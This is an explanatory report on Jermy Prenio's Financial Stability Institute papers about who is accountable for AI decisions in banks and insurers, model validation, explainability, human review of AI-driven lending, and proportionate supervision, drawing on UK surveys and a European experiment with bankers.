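# Jermy Prenio on human oversight and accountability for AI in financial institutions

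## Prenio's papers and the rules for financial models they start from

Banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers' questions, spot fraud and, increasingly, decide who gets a loan or an insurance policy and at what price. Financial supervisors, the public bodies that oversee these firms, have had to work out who is accountable for such decisions and how closely people must monitor the systems that make them. Jermy Prenio, of the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), has co-written three papers on those questions. He and his co-authors argue, roughly, that a firm's board and senior managers remain accountable for what its AI does, that people should step in where an AI decision could do harm, and that checks should be stricter where the stakes are higher.

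The FSI is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks. According to his BIS staff profile, *Jermy Prenio*, he joined the FSI in 2016, is a Principal Adviser there and writes mainly about technology. Earlier he was a regulator in the Philippines, where he headed the task force on Basel II, the international accord that let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against bad loans. He also worked in Washington for the Institute of International Finance, where he led the drafting of the global banking industry's views on international regulation.

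The FSI makes no binding rules. The BIS created it in 1998 to help supervisors strengthen their financial systems. According to the BIS's *About the FSI*, it does this by helping them apply global standards and sound supervisory practices. Other bodies set those standards, chiefly the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, and national authorities write the rules that firms must follow. All three papers state that the views in them are their authors' and not necessarily those of the BIS, and their recommendations are not binding unless an authority adopts them.

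### The three papers

In *Humans keeping AI in check* (2021), Prenio and his BIS colleague Jeffery Yong compared policy documents on AI from nine jurisdictions: the European Union, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States, Hong Kong and Singapore. They also interviewed the EU's banking and insurance authorities, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority. The sample leans towards Europe. Little in it had legal force at the time, because most of the documents were discussion papers or statements of principle and the only legislation, the EU's AI regulation, was still a proposal.

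In *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, Crisanto, Leuterio, Prenio and Yong (2024) updated that survey after ChatGPT had made generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, available to everyone. They read newer guidance from Brazil, China, the EU, Qatar, Singapore, the UK and the US, and talked to financial firms and authorities. They objected that the existing literature listed requirements without describing how to carry them out, so they worked through one case, underwriting, the process by which a lender or insurer decides whether to accept an applicant and on what terms. They chose it because the EU's AI Act, by then law, classes credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI. They concede that data on how financial firms use AI are "anecdotal at best".

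The most recent of the three papers, *Managing explanations*, deals only with complex AI models whose results nobody can fully explain. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) read guidelines on models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, asked whether advanced AI could comply with them, and proposed changes. They revise part of the earlier position, since they would sometimes let a firm use a model that it cannot fully explain. Their co-authors include Yong and Fernando Restoy, who chaired the FSI.

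Much of the first two papers reports regulators' guidance. When Prenio and his co-authors write that firms are expected to do something, they are usually summarising that guidance. Their own proposals are separate and take up less of the text.

### What a model is, and how firms check one

In a bank or an insurer, a model is a procedure that turns data into an estimate on which the firm then acts. Take a credit score. A lender knows an applicant's income, credit history and existing debts, and the model combines them into one number that stands for the chance that the applicant will repay. A very simple version might be a weighted sum:

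score = a × income + b × years of good credit history − c × existing debt

The lender's statisticians estimate the weights a, b and c from past loans, and the lender refuses applicants who score below a cut-off it sets. With a formula like this, anyone can work out how an extra thousand pounds of debt affects an applicant's chances.

Prenio and his co-authors use the term "traditional model", which Prenio and Yong define as a model without AI or machine learning that authorities have already examined or written guidelines for. A machine-learning model can do the same job, but an algorithm works out from the data how the inputs relate to the result, and that relationship may involve thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that affect one another. The line between the two kinds of model is unclear because there is no globally accepted definition of AI for financial regulation. Crisanto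 and colleagues warn that the broad national definitions may include basic statistical models that the industry has used for many years.

Firms also use models to assess their own balance sheets. Under the Basel rules, a bank can, with its supervisor's approval, use its own estimates of how likely its borrowers are to default to calculate its regulatory capital, the cushion it must hold against losses. If the model underestimates the risk of default, the cushion will be too small.

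The rules therefore require validation, which means testing whether a model's method is sound, whether it suits its purpose and whether it predicts well. Validators must be independent of the people who built the model. They check that the data are accurate and complete, challenge the assumptions, and run backtests, which compare old predictions with what later happened. If a model gave each of a thousand borrowers a 2% chance of default, about twenty should have defaulted. If sixty did, either the model was wrong or the world has changed since its developers fitted it. Prenio and Yong cite the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of such a change, when consumers moved online quickly enough to alter the data that firms were feeding into their models.

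Validation is one part of model risk management (MRM), along with governance, documentation and monitoring. Firms use MRM to limit harm from wrong or misused models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found much the same elements in every national guideline they read. The board and senior management oversee the arrangements. Developers write down the model's theory, assumptions and limitations, validators test it, staff keep monitoring it once it is in use, and internal auditors check that all this happens. Firms also rate each model's risk by how much depends on it, how complex it is and how it could affect customers, and they check the riskier ones harder and more often.

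The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the oldest guideline in that group in 2011. US agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and parallel notices, so the 2024 and 2025 papers describe the American rules as they stood before that date.

### Prudential and conduct supervision

Two kinds of supervisor may examine the same credit-scoring model. Prudential supervisors oversee a firm's financial soundness, so they would be concerned if the model rated risky borrowers as safe, because the bank could lose money. Conduct supervisors oversee how a firm treats its customers, so they would be concerned if the model led the bank to reject good applicants from one ethnic group, even if the bank's profits never suffered.

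Some authorities supervise both prudential soundness and conduct. Prenio and Yong observe that most insurance supervisors have an explicit conduct mandate, whereas the international standards for banks focus on prudential matters. They also argue that unfair treatment can become a prudential problem, because a bank seen as discriminatory could lose so many customers that it runs short of cash or even becomes insolvent. Fairness usually lies outside a prudential supervisor's remit and expertise, so Prenio and Yong want prudential and conduct authorities to coordinate when overseeing AI.

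### Explainability

Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused them because their income was £30,000 and would have made an offer if it had been £45,000. An explanation like this, which identifies the smallest change that would have altered the result, is called a counterfactual. It gives the applicant something to act on or dispute without explaining how the model works.

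They distinguish this from interpretability, the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of if-then rules, is interpretable and therefore also explainable. A deep neural network is not interpretable, because nobody can trace how its many parameters interact to turn input into output, but analysts can still probe it from outside and offer some explanation of its behaviour. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are even harder to explain. They have billions of parameters and choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

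On this account, explainability comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on who wants the explanation. A validator or supervisor mostly needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants, while a refused applicant wants the reason for one decision.

Two of Prenio's papers give "explainability" and "interpretability" opposite meanings, which can confuse anyone who reads them together. In the 2025 paper, explainability concerns why a model gave a certain output, and interpretability concerns how it got there. Crisanto and colleagues had earlier used the terms the other way round, following the US standards institute NIST. Prenio and Yong co-wrote both papers. The 2025 paper acknowledges the opposite usage in a footnote, and this report uses its definitions.

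### Five principles, and a longer list

Prenio and Yong used the documents they collected to identify five principles that regulators shared. Regulators have different names for similar ideas, so Prenio and Yong relied on their own judgement to group them.

- Reliability, or soundness: the model gives accurate results and goes on doing so as conditions change.
- Accountability: the firm has clear roles for its use of AI, and a named body or person must answer for the results.
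- Transparency: the firm can explain the model's outputs, keeps records that an auditor can follow, and tells customers about AI-driven decisions that affect them.
- Fairness: the model does not produce discriminatory outcomes. Regulators seldom define the word further, and researchers have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions of it.
- Ethics: the firm does not exploit or harm customers by any route, discrimination being only one. Using data that someone obtained illegally would be another. The Dutch central bank's principles extend to whether a firm should use AI at all.

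Data privacy, reliance on outside suppliers and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running through a disruption) also came up in the documents, but Prenio and Yong did not include them among the five.

In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues still found reliability, accountability, transparency and fairness throughout the newer guidance, which gave more detail on how firms should meet them. Explainability, data privacy, safety and security had become separate themes. Generative AI had also raised concerns about intellectual property, because developers train these systems on other people's work, and sustainability, because the systems use so much electricity. Regulators were also writing more about customer redress and staff training.

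By contrast, regulators had come to mention ethics by name less often. Crisanto and colleagues describe it as "somewhat folded into" governance and accountability, though they discuss it under a heading shared with fairness and safety. Its placement seems to matter little. Their more important point is that the themes depend on one another. Without transparency it is hard to judge whether a model is reliable or fair, or to hold anyone to account for it, but making a model more precise may require more data and parameters, which makes it harder to explain.

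### The premise

Prenio and Yong's argument rests on the claim that most of the issues AI raises in a financial firm already arise with traditional models, although "the perspective might be different". They make an exception for fairness, which supervisors do not usually consider explicitly when they assess a traditional model. Crisanto and colleagues kept the same starting premise three years later, writing that the risks of AI in finance are the usual ones, even if AI makes some of them worse.

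The evidence for it in 2021 was a table that compares, principle by principle, what regulators expect of AI models with what they expect of traditional ones. In the row on reliability, the first entry lists standard requirements for supervising any model. Firms validate the model, decide how to measure its accuracy, update it and check the quality of the data. The second entry gives the difference with AI, which is that regulators look at reliability with a view to preventing harm to consumers, such as discrimination.

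Prenio and Yong use a credit-scoring example from Luxembourg's financial supervisor, in which a group of people hardly appears in a lender's historical data. The algorithm has learnt that such applicants got few loans in the past, so it gives them poor scores now. An ordinary backtest could easily miss this, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender may be turning away profitable customers, which is a familiar reliability problem. The applicants may also be losing access to credit for no good reason, and regulators stress this harm when the model is an AI one.

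If the premise holds, supervisors can start from the standards and laws they already have for models and add to them where AI differs. Those standards already make a firm's board and senior management responsible for the models it uses.

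## Who is accountable for an AI decision

Supervisors hold a firm's board and senior management ultimately responsible for whatever the firm does, and "rightly so", according to Prenio and Yong. They concede that a model people build by hand can be as biased or as wrong as an AI one, but a supervisor can then hold a person unambiguously accountable. Nobody can do that to an algorithm, because it can't be fired or fined. Accountability for an AI decision therefore has to rest on particular people in the firm, and Prenio and Yong think that assigning it to them "firmly and clearly" is key to making rules on AI work.

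The duty rests on principle 14 of the Basel Core Principles for banks and principle 7 of the Insurance Core Principles for insurers, both of which cover corporate governance. Basel principle 15 and insurance principle 17 deal more directly with risk models. They make the board and senior management ultimately responsible for the use of such models and require them to understand the consequences and limitations of the outputs. This is less than understanding how a model works internally, and the difference matters a great deal when a model is too complex for anyone to follow.

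### The postcode case

Accountability is harder to assign further down the firm. Prenio and Yong imagine an algorithm that systematically denies loans to black applicants living in a certain postcode. They leave open whether the developer, the head of the credit department or the chief executive should be responsible.

The developer, the head of credit and the chief executive could all have contributed, and each can blame the other two. Suppose the bank never gave the algorithm anyone's race. The developer trained it on past loans, and it picked up a mix of address, job and spending history that happens to single out black residents of one area. The developer checked that the model predicted defaults well overall, but did not break the results down by race and postcode. The head of credit put the model into use, set the cut-off score and saw nothing odd in the total number of refusals. The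 chief executive had approved a plan to automate lending and do without most of the staff who used to read applications.

The existing principles are enough for the supervisor, because the board and senior management answer for the refusals, whoever made the mistake. But the principles do not specify who at the bank should have caught the problem, and if that is nobody's job, the problem may go on for years.

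Crisanto and colleagues describe who does what in underwriting. The model owner, a person or a team, has overall responsibility for developing, implementing and using the model. Developers build, test, evaluate and document it. Users are the credit officers or insurance underwriters who rely on its output to make decisions.

In the postcode case, the owner would most naturally be the head of credit, who would have to answer for the pattern of refusals despite not having written the code. The developers would answer only for whether they tested the model properly and recorded what they had not tested. A credit officer sees one application at a time and would struggle to notice the pattern, but an officer who did notice and said nothing would have to explain why.

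This is better than three people blaming each other, but it leaves gaps. If the owner is a team, there is again no single person to ask. If the bank refuses applications automatically, there may be no user. Everyone may also have done their job as written. The owner asked for the usual tests and the developers ran them, but nobody's role included comparing refusals by race within a postcode. Crisanto and colleagues want firms to allocate roles clearly across the whole life of an AI system, from design to deployment. On that view, the missing test is a failure to allocate roles, for which senior management is responsible.

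Good records at least help establish the facts. Under the guidance that Crisanto and colleagues reviewed, firms should keep logs of who changed a model, what they did and when. These logs help less, as Prenio and Yong point out, if nobody can tell which component of the algorithm is causing the errors.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct supervisor, 84% of British firms reported having a person or team accountable for AI, according to Tech Monitor. Executives were accountable in 72% of firms, and developers and data teams in 64%. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms must have named both. These firms may divide the work carefully, as in the arrangement above, or they may have two answers to the postcode question.

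### What the firm owes the customer

In the accountability described so far, staff answer to the board and the board answers to the supervisor, but a refused applicant has no role in this. Prenio and Yong use "external accountability" for the firm's duty to tell customers about AI-driven decisions that affect them and to let them question and appeal those decisions.

Their main example comes from the fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) principles that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in 2018. Under these principles, a firm that uses AI should give customers and applicants channels to ask about decisions that affect them, appeal against them and request a review. During the review, the firm should take account of any relevant, verified extra information that the customer supplies.

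Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman a loan because her file contains an unpaid debt. She asks why, learns about the debt, and sends proof that it belongs to another person with the same name. Under the FEAT principles, the lender should reconsider her application with the corrected record, not just rerun the model on the old data. Prenio and Yong note that this is not entirely new, since Americans already have a legal right to see the credit report behind their score and to have mistakes in it fixed.

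Crisanto and colleagues find a similar provision for extra information in EU law. The EU's AI Act also entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision.

An appeal works well for a wrong debt on one woman's file, but it would do much less for the applicants in the postcode, because each of them sees only their own refusal. Prenio and Yong cite a related point from Germany's financial supervisor, which said in 2018 that consumers might not know they are being discriminated against. Somebody inside the firm still has to look at the refusals together. External accountability also depends on identifying who made the decision and explaining how they reached it, and both become difficult when the firm did not build the model.

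### When the firm did not build the model

Many firms buy their AI from suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third-party systems made up a third of all uses of AI. In the next survey, which the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, the share was 39%, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among systems that firms rated highly material, it was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. The regulators caution against comparing the surveys closely because the mix of firms changed, but firms seem to depend on suppliers most for the systems they consider most material.

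A board is accountable for what its suppliers provide, just as it is for what its own staff do. Regulators expect the firm to secure this through its contracts with suppliers. According to Crisanto and colleagues, these contracts usually require the supplier to provide evidence that the model suits the firm's purpose, test results showing that it works, and information about its assumptions and limitations. Suppliers typically also have to monitor performance and modify the model over time. Some countries require a clause that lets the supervisor audit the supplier.

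Crisanto and colleagues call the principle sound but challenging in practice. A supplier may refuse to reveal its code because the code is what it sells, and forcing disclosure could discourage others from developing models. Some insurers told Crisanto and colleagues that the big cloud and AI providers have a lot of bargaining power. A small lender that needs a large technology company's model may have to take the contract it is offered. Firms at Bank of England roundtables complained that AI providers still do not understand the rules regulated firms must follow, and that this slows negotiations, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

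Technology firms that sell AI services favour a different arrangement, "shared responsibility", which they borrow from cloud computing. In cloud computing, roughly, the provider looks after the data centre and the customer looks after what it runs there. Under the same arrangement for AI, each side would answer for what it controls. The company that built the underlying model would be responsible for documenting it, and the bank for how it retrains and uses the model.

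Crisanto and colleagues doubt that the proposal is enough for underwriting, but they think it could work for reliability, because a bank can monitor how a purchased model performs on its customers without seeing the code. In the postcode case, the bank could find the pattern by comparing its refusals, even if the cause lay in the supplier's model.

A bank that adapts a supplier's AI model may be unable to explain a decision to an applicant if the underlying model influences the decision more than the bank's own adjustments do. The supplier could explain it directly, but Crisanto and colleagues argue that financial authorities would then need to identify and oversee suppliers. They also expect customers to blame the bank whether it built the model or bought it, so the bank's reputation would suffer for the supplier's failings as well as its own.

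More companies are involved in banking-as-a-service, where a bank lends through another company's app or website. The bank typically makes the credit decision, but the customer deals with the other company, which may not be subject to financial regulation. If the bank bought its model from a vendor, three companies are involved in a single refusal. An applicant who wants to appeal knows only the app, whose owner did not make the decision, and the bank may not be able to explain the model. Crisanto and colleagues say it is unclear who should be responsible for informing customers and hearing their appeals. They suggest that authorities review their rules for such arrangements, which is sensible but leaves open whom the applicant should contact.

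Crisanto and colleagues are a little firmer about supervising large providers directly. Most authorities rely on each bank or insurer to manage its own suppliers. But a firm may not be able to see how well a supplier controls its risks, and no single firm can judge what would happen if a supplier to hundreds of firms broke down. The main AI providers are also the main cloud providers, which makes the concentration worse. According to DIGIT, three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the 2026 survey. A few countries already oversee critical suppliers directly or plan to, and Crisanto and colleagues think the case for it is getting stronger, provided that authorities have the legal power.

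But their case is mostly about outages and cyber attacks. Even if a supervisor made sure that a provider's data centres never failed, the applicant in the postcode could still be left without an explanation. British authorities have begun to look at both problems. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, addressed to Parliament's Treasury Committee, describes work with industry on the risk of relying on a few model providers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human supervision, sets out expectations for technology providers as well as financial firms.

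### What a board has to understand

One objection to holding boards accountable for AI is that they cannot answer for something they do not understand, and surveys give this some support. In 2024, 46% of British firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed to understand it completely, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The law firm's summary attributes the partial understanding largely to firms using models they bought.

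A newer figure covers only third-party systems. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). The two surveys seem to have measured different things, so this is not evidence that understanding has halved. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they were assessing themselves. The reliance on assurances is still concerning given the contracts described above, because firms fall back on the supplier's word when they cannot check a system themselves.

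Crisanto and colleagues reply that boards need more expertise. Directors and senior managers should know enough about AI to challenge AI-driven decisions and to judge what they mean for the firm's strategy. Staff need the skills to build, run and independently check the systems. Authorities might specify the expertise they expect from firms that plan to use more AI in their core business. However, a firm with only low-risk uses would not have to hire data scientists to understand a large language model fully. The skills are also scarce, and Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which a lack of AI talent was a "critical barrier" to deployment.

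Prenio and Yong had earlier suggested that if board members without a technical background can understand the general concept of a model, supervisors most likely can too. They meant this as a test for firms to judge whether they had explained a model well enough for a supervisor, but it also sets a rough minimum for what the board should understand. That minimum is low, because a director could understand that the lending model compares applicants with past borrowers without knowing that it is shutting out black residents of one postcode.

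The better reply to the objection is probably in the core principles, which call for directors to understand consequences and limitations. According to Financial Institutions News, firms at the Bank of England's roundtables called the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings untenable for complex AI. If they are right, no amount of training will enable a board to follow the parameters. But a board can still insist on knowing whom the model refuses, where it performs badly, who checks it and who has the power to switch it off, just as chief executives answer for work they could not do themselves. The objection still mostly holds for bought models, because the supplier may not have disclosed their limitations.

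### Named managers in the UK

Britain has gone further than most countries in holding individuals responsible. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm must set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in that area, a regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. For an AI decision, this would identify an accountable person, at least at the top of the firm.

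In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority used the regime to fine TSB's former chief information officer over the bank's failed computer migration of 2018, because he had not done enough to supervise the outsourcing. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who relied on a supplier's assurances about an AI model would face much the same question of whether they had taken reasonable steps.

Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA told firms using agentic AI that their regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A month earlier, the FCA had published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says the document helps firms apply the existing rules. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment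 Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects of them. This is a serious complaint, because managers can hardly judge which steps are reasonable without knowing what the regulator expects.

Penalties may settle who is accountable for an AI decision sooner than guidance does. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to respond to the failings it found at more than 200 companies with supervision and enforcement. The FCA has also proposed letting firms appoint some senior managers without its prior approval, as long as they notify it. Lawyers in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* think this could let unsuitable people in. If the roles affected include those responsible for AI, the FCA would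 no longer be able to check before an appointment whether the candidate understands the systems they will have to answer for.

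## What human intervention is for, and how much each use needs

A bank can make a manager accountable for its lending model without having anyone look at the model's decisions before they reach customers. Regulators' guidance on AI also calls for human involvement, and uses three terms for it. Suppose a woman applies online for a £10,000 loan and the bank's model scores her just below the cut-off.

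With a human-in-the-loop, a person intervenes in the AI system's decision cycle. For example, a credit officer would see a loan applicant's score and file before the bank replied, and could change the result. With a human-on-the-loop, people intervene while the firm is designing the system and in later reviews. If the system refused the applicant, she would hear within seconds. Staff would have chosen the cut-off and tested the model months earlier. They might examine a sample of refusals at the end of the quarter, but nobody would consider her case unless it was in the sample.

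The newest term, human-in-control, means that people have primacy in making critical decisions. The officer would decide on her loan and treat the score as advice, whereas an officer in the loop might only confirm the system's result. Crisanto and colleagues, who report the term, do not specify which decisions are critical. A bank could apply the term to her loan, or only to larger matters such as whether to keep using the model.

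Not everyone uses these words the same way. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a consultation in 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in which a human on the loop may also step into a live case, for instance when the system reports low confidence in its answer. Under that definition, an officer might well have looked at her borderline score.

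### Overrides in credit-risk models

Bankers overruled models long before AI. Suppose a bank's credit-risk model gives a small building firm a 2% chance of default, and a loan officer who knows that the firm has just lost its main client raises the figure to 5%. The Basel rules on internal ratings allow this, but they require the bank to have written guidance on how staff combine their judgement with the model's results, to record each override, and to track how the overridden ratings perform. The bank can then check whether the default rate among such borrowers is closer to the officers' 5% or the model's 2%, and so whether the overrides made the ratings more accurate.

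Prenio and Yong write that banks have to monitor overrides of a traditional model as departures from it. Regulators see human intervention in an AI model more as a necessity, because they want someone to stop unfair or unethical decisions. The difference is one of emphasis, since the Basel rules also require people to review ratings for errors that stem from the model's known weaknesses.

The change of purpose makes human intervention harder to assess. A lender can eventually use defaults to check whether the officer was right about the builder, but it has no comparable evidence when an officer overrules a refusal because it looked unfair.

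### Doubts about the reviewer

Prenio and Yong report the expectation with little confidence that it will work. Citing the French supervisor ACPR, they warn that a reviewer who overrules a correct result could be liable for the mistake. They add that reviewers may accept the model's results to avoid having to justify a different view. Both pressures encourage officers to agree with the model, because they can cite it in their defence if the score is bad, whereas an officer who wrongly overrules it has only their own judgement to cite.

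Reviewers who overrule the model may introduce their own biases. They also make the decision harder to explain, because the bank must account for the reviewer's subjective reasons as well as the model's output. Prenio and Yong see "some irony" in using people as a safeguard against unfair results that largely reflect human flaws. For example, if a lending model learnt its bias from loan officers' past decisions, the bank would be relying on current loan officers to catch that same bias.

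Human review also reduces the efficiency a firm gains from AI. Crisanto and colleagues cite JPMorgan Chase, which expected to process 230,000 customer-identity files in 2025, up from about 155,000 in 2022, with 20% fewer staff. That is roughly 85% more files per employee, and most of the gain would disappear if someone had to reread each file.

Crisanto and colleagues add that a system which approves loan applications by itself could seem to contradict the requirement for human intervention, but they don't settle whether it does. That depends on which form of involvement the regulator wants. Automatic approval rules out a human in the loop for every loan, but allows a human on the loop. A lender can also approve clear cases automatically and send the rest to staff. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, describes lending in which risk analysts review the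 unclear cases. Staff would then review the applications most likely to be wrongly refused, though an automatic approval can also do harm if the borrower can't afford the loan.

### An experiment with bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether professionals correct a biased AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, about half of them from banking.

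The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. In the lending half of the study, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, which an investment turned into 300. Applicants chose how much to pay back, and the average was 108. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" one left out gender and nationality.

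Each banker chose one applicant to lend to from each of twelve pairs. Some bankers had no AI, some had grades from the fair model, and some had grades from the generic one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The bankers earned money according to how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid. The researchers told everyone in the AI groups which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The human resources staff did the same task with job applicants, whose performance was the number of sums they could do in five minutes.

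The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Yet the generic model's bias still affected their choices, and those who used it chose Italians less often.

The findings on gender are less clear. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women. The conference paper reports that this preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the same experiment, describes a milder effect in its detailed analysis, where both models reduced the overall preference for women and the reversal appeared among male professionals.

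The longer report also gives the bankers' results in points:

| Bankers' group | Average repaid by the applicants they chose | Average repaid by the applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |

The bankers without AI did no better than chance, and the bankers with AI did no better than those without. The last column probably overstates the models' performance, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 people. Even so, the bankers disregarded useful advice without screening out the bias that came with it.

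The experiment best supports Prenio and Yong's concern about reviewers' own biases. The professionals' stated preferences for men or women, Germans or Italians, influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. The experiment gives less support to the idea that reviewers defer to the model, and the conference paper concludes that the professionals were averse to the algorithm. But they did not have to defend overrides to a manager and could not be held liable for them. Prenio and Yong expect those pressures to make reviewers defer, so deference might be much more common in a real credit department.

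The study's design also left the professionals with little to contribute, because they saw the same six characteristics that the generic model used and could not ask for anything else. A real officer can sometimes find information the model lacks. HIIG's examples are an applicant whose income has changed suddenly because of parental benefits and one who could offer property as security. The study is better evidence against having people recheck the same data than against human review in general.

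Users of the two models rated them as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which was which. How much people said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. Both findings matter to any supervisor who plans to check on reviewers by asking them.

The researchers afterwards interviewed thirteen of the professionals, who tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the official summary, concludes that firms should stop relying on individual overseers alone and should monitor the decisions that people and AI reach together. This would bring back something like the Basel override log, with the results broken down by group as well as by default rate.

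### Scaling the requirements to the use

If human review is expensive and unreliable, it makes sense to save it for decisions where it matters. Prenio and Yong's answer is proportionality, with stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI and lighter ones for the rest. They report that authorities were already considering this, and that some were thinking of requiring a board-approved AI strategy from firms whose AI use passed certain thresholds.

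They propose their own scheme for sorting AI models. It separates customer-facing models from internal ones, then divides the customer-facing ones by impact and the internal ones by whether the firm needs its supervisor's approval to use them.

| Use of AI | Example | Requirements | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | – | General rules on governance, risk management and data privacy | Ordinary work of prudential supervisors |
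| Customer-facing, low impact | Support chatbot | General rules, plus fairness, ethics and data privacy | Ordinary work of conduct supervisors |
| Customer-facing, high impact | Assessing creditworthiness | General rules, plus stricter requirements on all five principles and data privacy, including duties to customers | Closer scrutiny by conduct supervisors, industry-wide reviews |
| Internal, no approval needed | Administrative processes | General rules only | Ordinary work of prudential supervisors |
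| Internal, approval needed | Calculating regulatory capital | General rules, plus stricter reliability, accountability and transparency, but no duties to customers | Closer scrutiny by prudential supervisors, industry-wide reviews |

The scheme is easy to apply and matches the split between conduct and prudential supervision. It works less well for internal models that affect customers. Customers don't interact directly with a fraud detector, but a false alarm can stop someone from paying their rent. Crisanto and colleagues describe systems that flag unusual payments for staff to approve or reject. This puts a human in the loop for a use that might well count as an internal process under the scheme.

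A larger gap is that the scheme does not specify how much human intervention each class needs. Prenio and Yong treat human involvement as part of accountability, so stricter accountability presumably means more human involvement. They also note that guidance on fairness and ethics generally requires a human either in the loop or on the loop. For a high-impact lending model, it is therefore unclear whether a person must see each application or only review the system from time to time, and that choice determines most of the cost.

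### A chatbot that starts to lend

Another difficulty is that the impact of a use can change, as the scheme's own example of a low-impact use, a support chatbot, shows. In 2021 such a chatbot mostly answered questions. In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues described one at the Singaporean bank DBS that executes loan applications and instantly transfers the money to successful applicants.

A bank chatbot that explains fees and opening hours belongs in the low-impact class, and a wrong answer is usually just a nuisance. If the bank then lets it take loan applications, obtain credit scores and pay out the money, the chatbot belongs in the high-impact class. The bank now owes applicants an explanation and a way to appeal, and conduct supervisors should look at the chatbot more closely. But the scheme includes no step for detecting the change, so a chatbot filed under "customer support" at launch could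 easily stay there.

The chatbot can make mistakes of its own, which the bank would overlook if it also argued that the chatbot is only a front end and that the scoring model makes the decision. If the chatbot records a customer's annual income as monthly, the scoring model will correctly process a figure that is twelve times too high. Because payment is instant, an officer would have no time to catch the error, and a review at the end of the quarter would find the borrower already in debt.

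The EU's AI Act would classify the chatbot by its purpose. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk uses, which include credit assessment. The chatbot would become high-risk if it started judging whether applicants could repay, however small the loans. If it only passed applications to a separate scoring model, that model would be high-risk and the chatbot probably would not.

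For high-risk systems, the Act puts most of the duties on the provider, which must build the system so that people can oversee it. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, arrange suitable human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and questions whether the overseer is bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. A credit officer can check a misrecorded income against a payslip, but has no such document to consult when the provider and the bank define fairness differently.

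Other authorities define high risk differently. Crisanto and colleagues report that Qatar's central bank considers whether a system could seriously harm the firm's operations or the financial system. Under that test, a chatbot that makes small loans might not count as high-risk, even if it treated applicants badly, but a capital model probably would. For high-risk systems, Qatar requires the firm to give the human overseer the tools and authority to intervene, including a "stop" button or similar control.

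### Oversight of AI agents

The lending chatbot is a simple case of agentic AI. The Financial Stability Board's consultation, open for comment until 22 July 2026, covers such systems in more detail than Prenio's papers do. Its twelve practices are non-binding options, and firms should apply them in proportion to their size and the particular use of AI.

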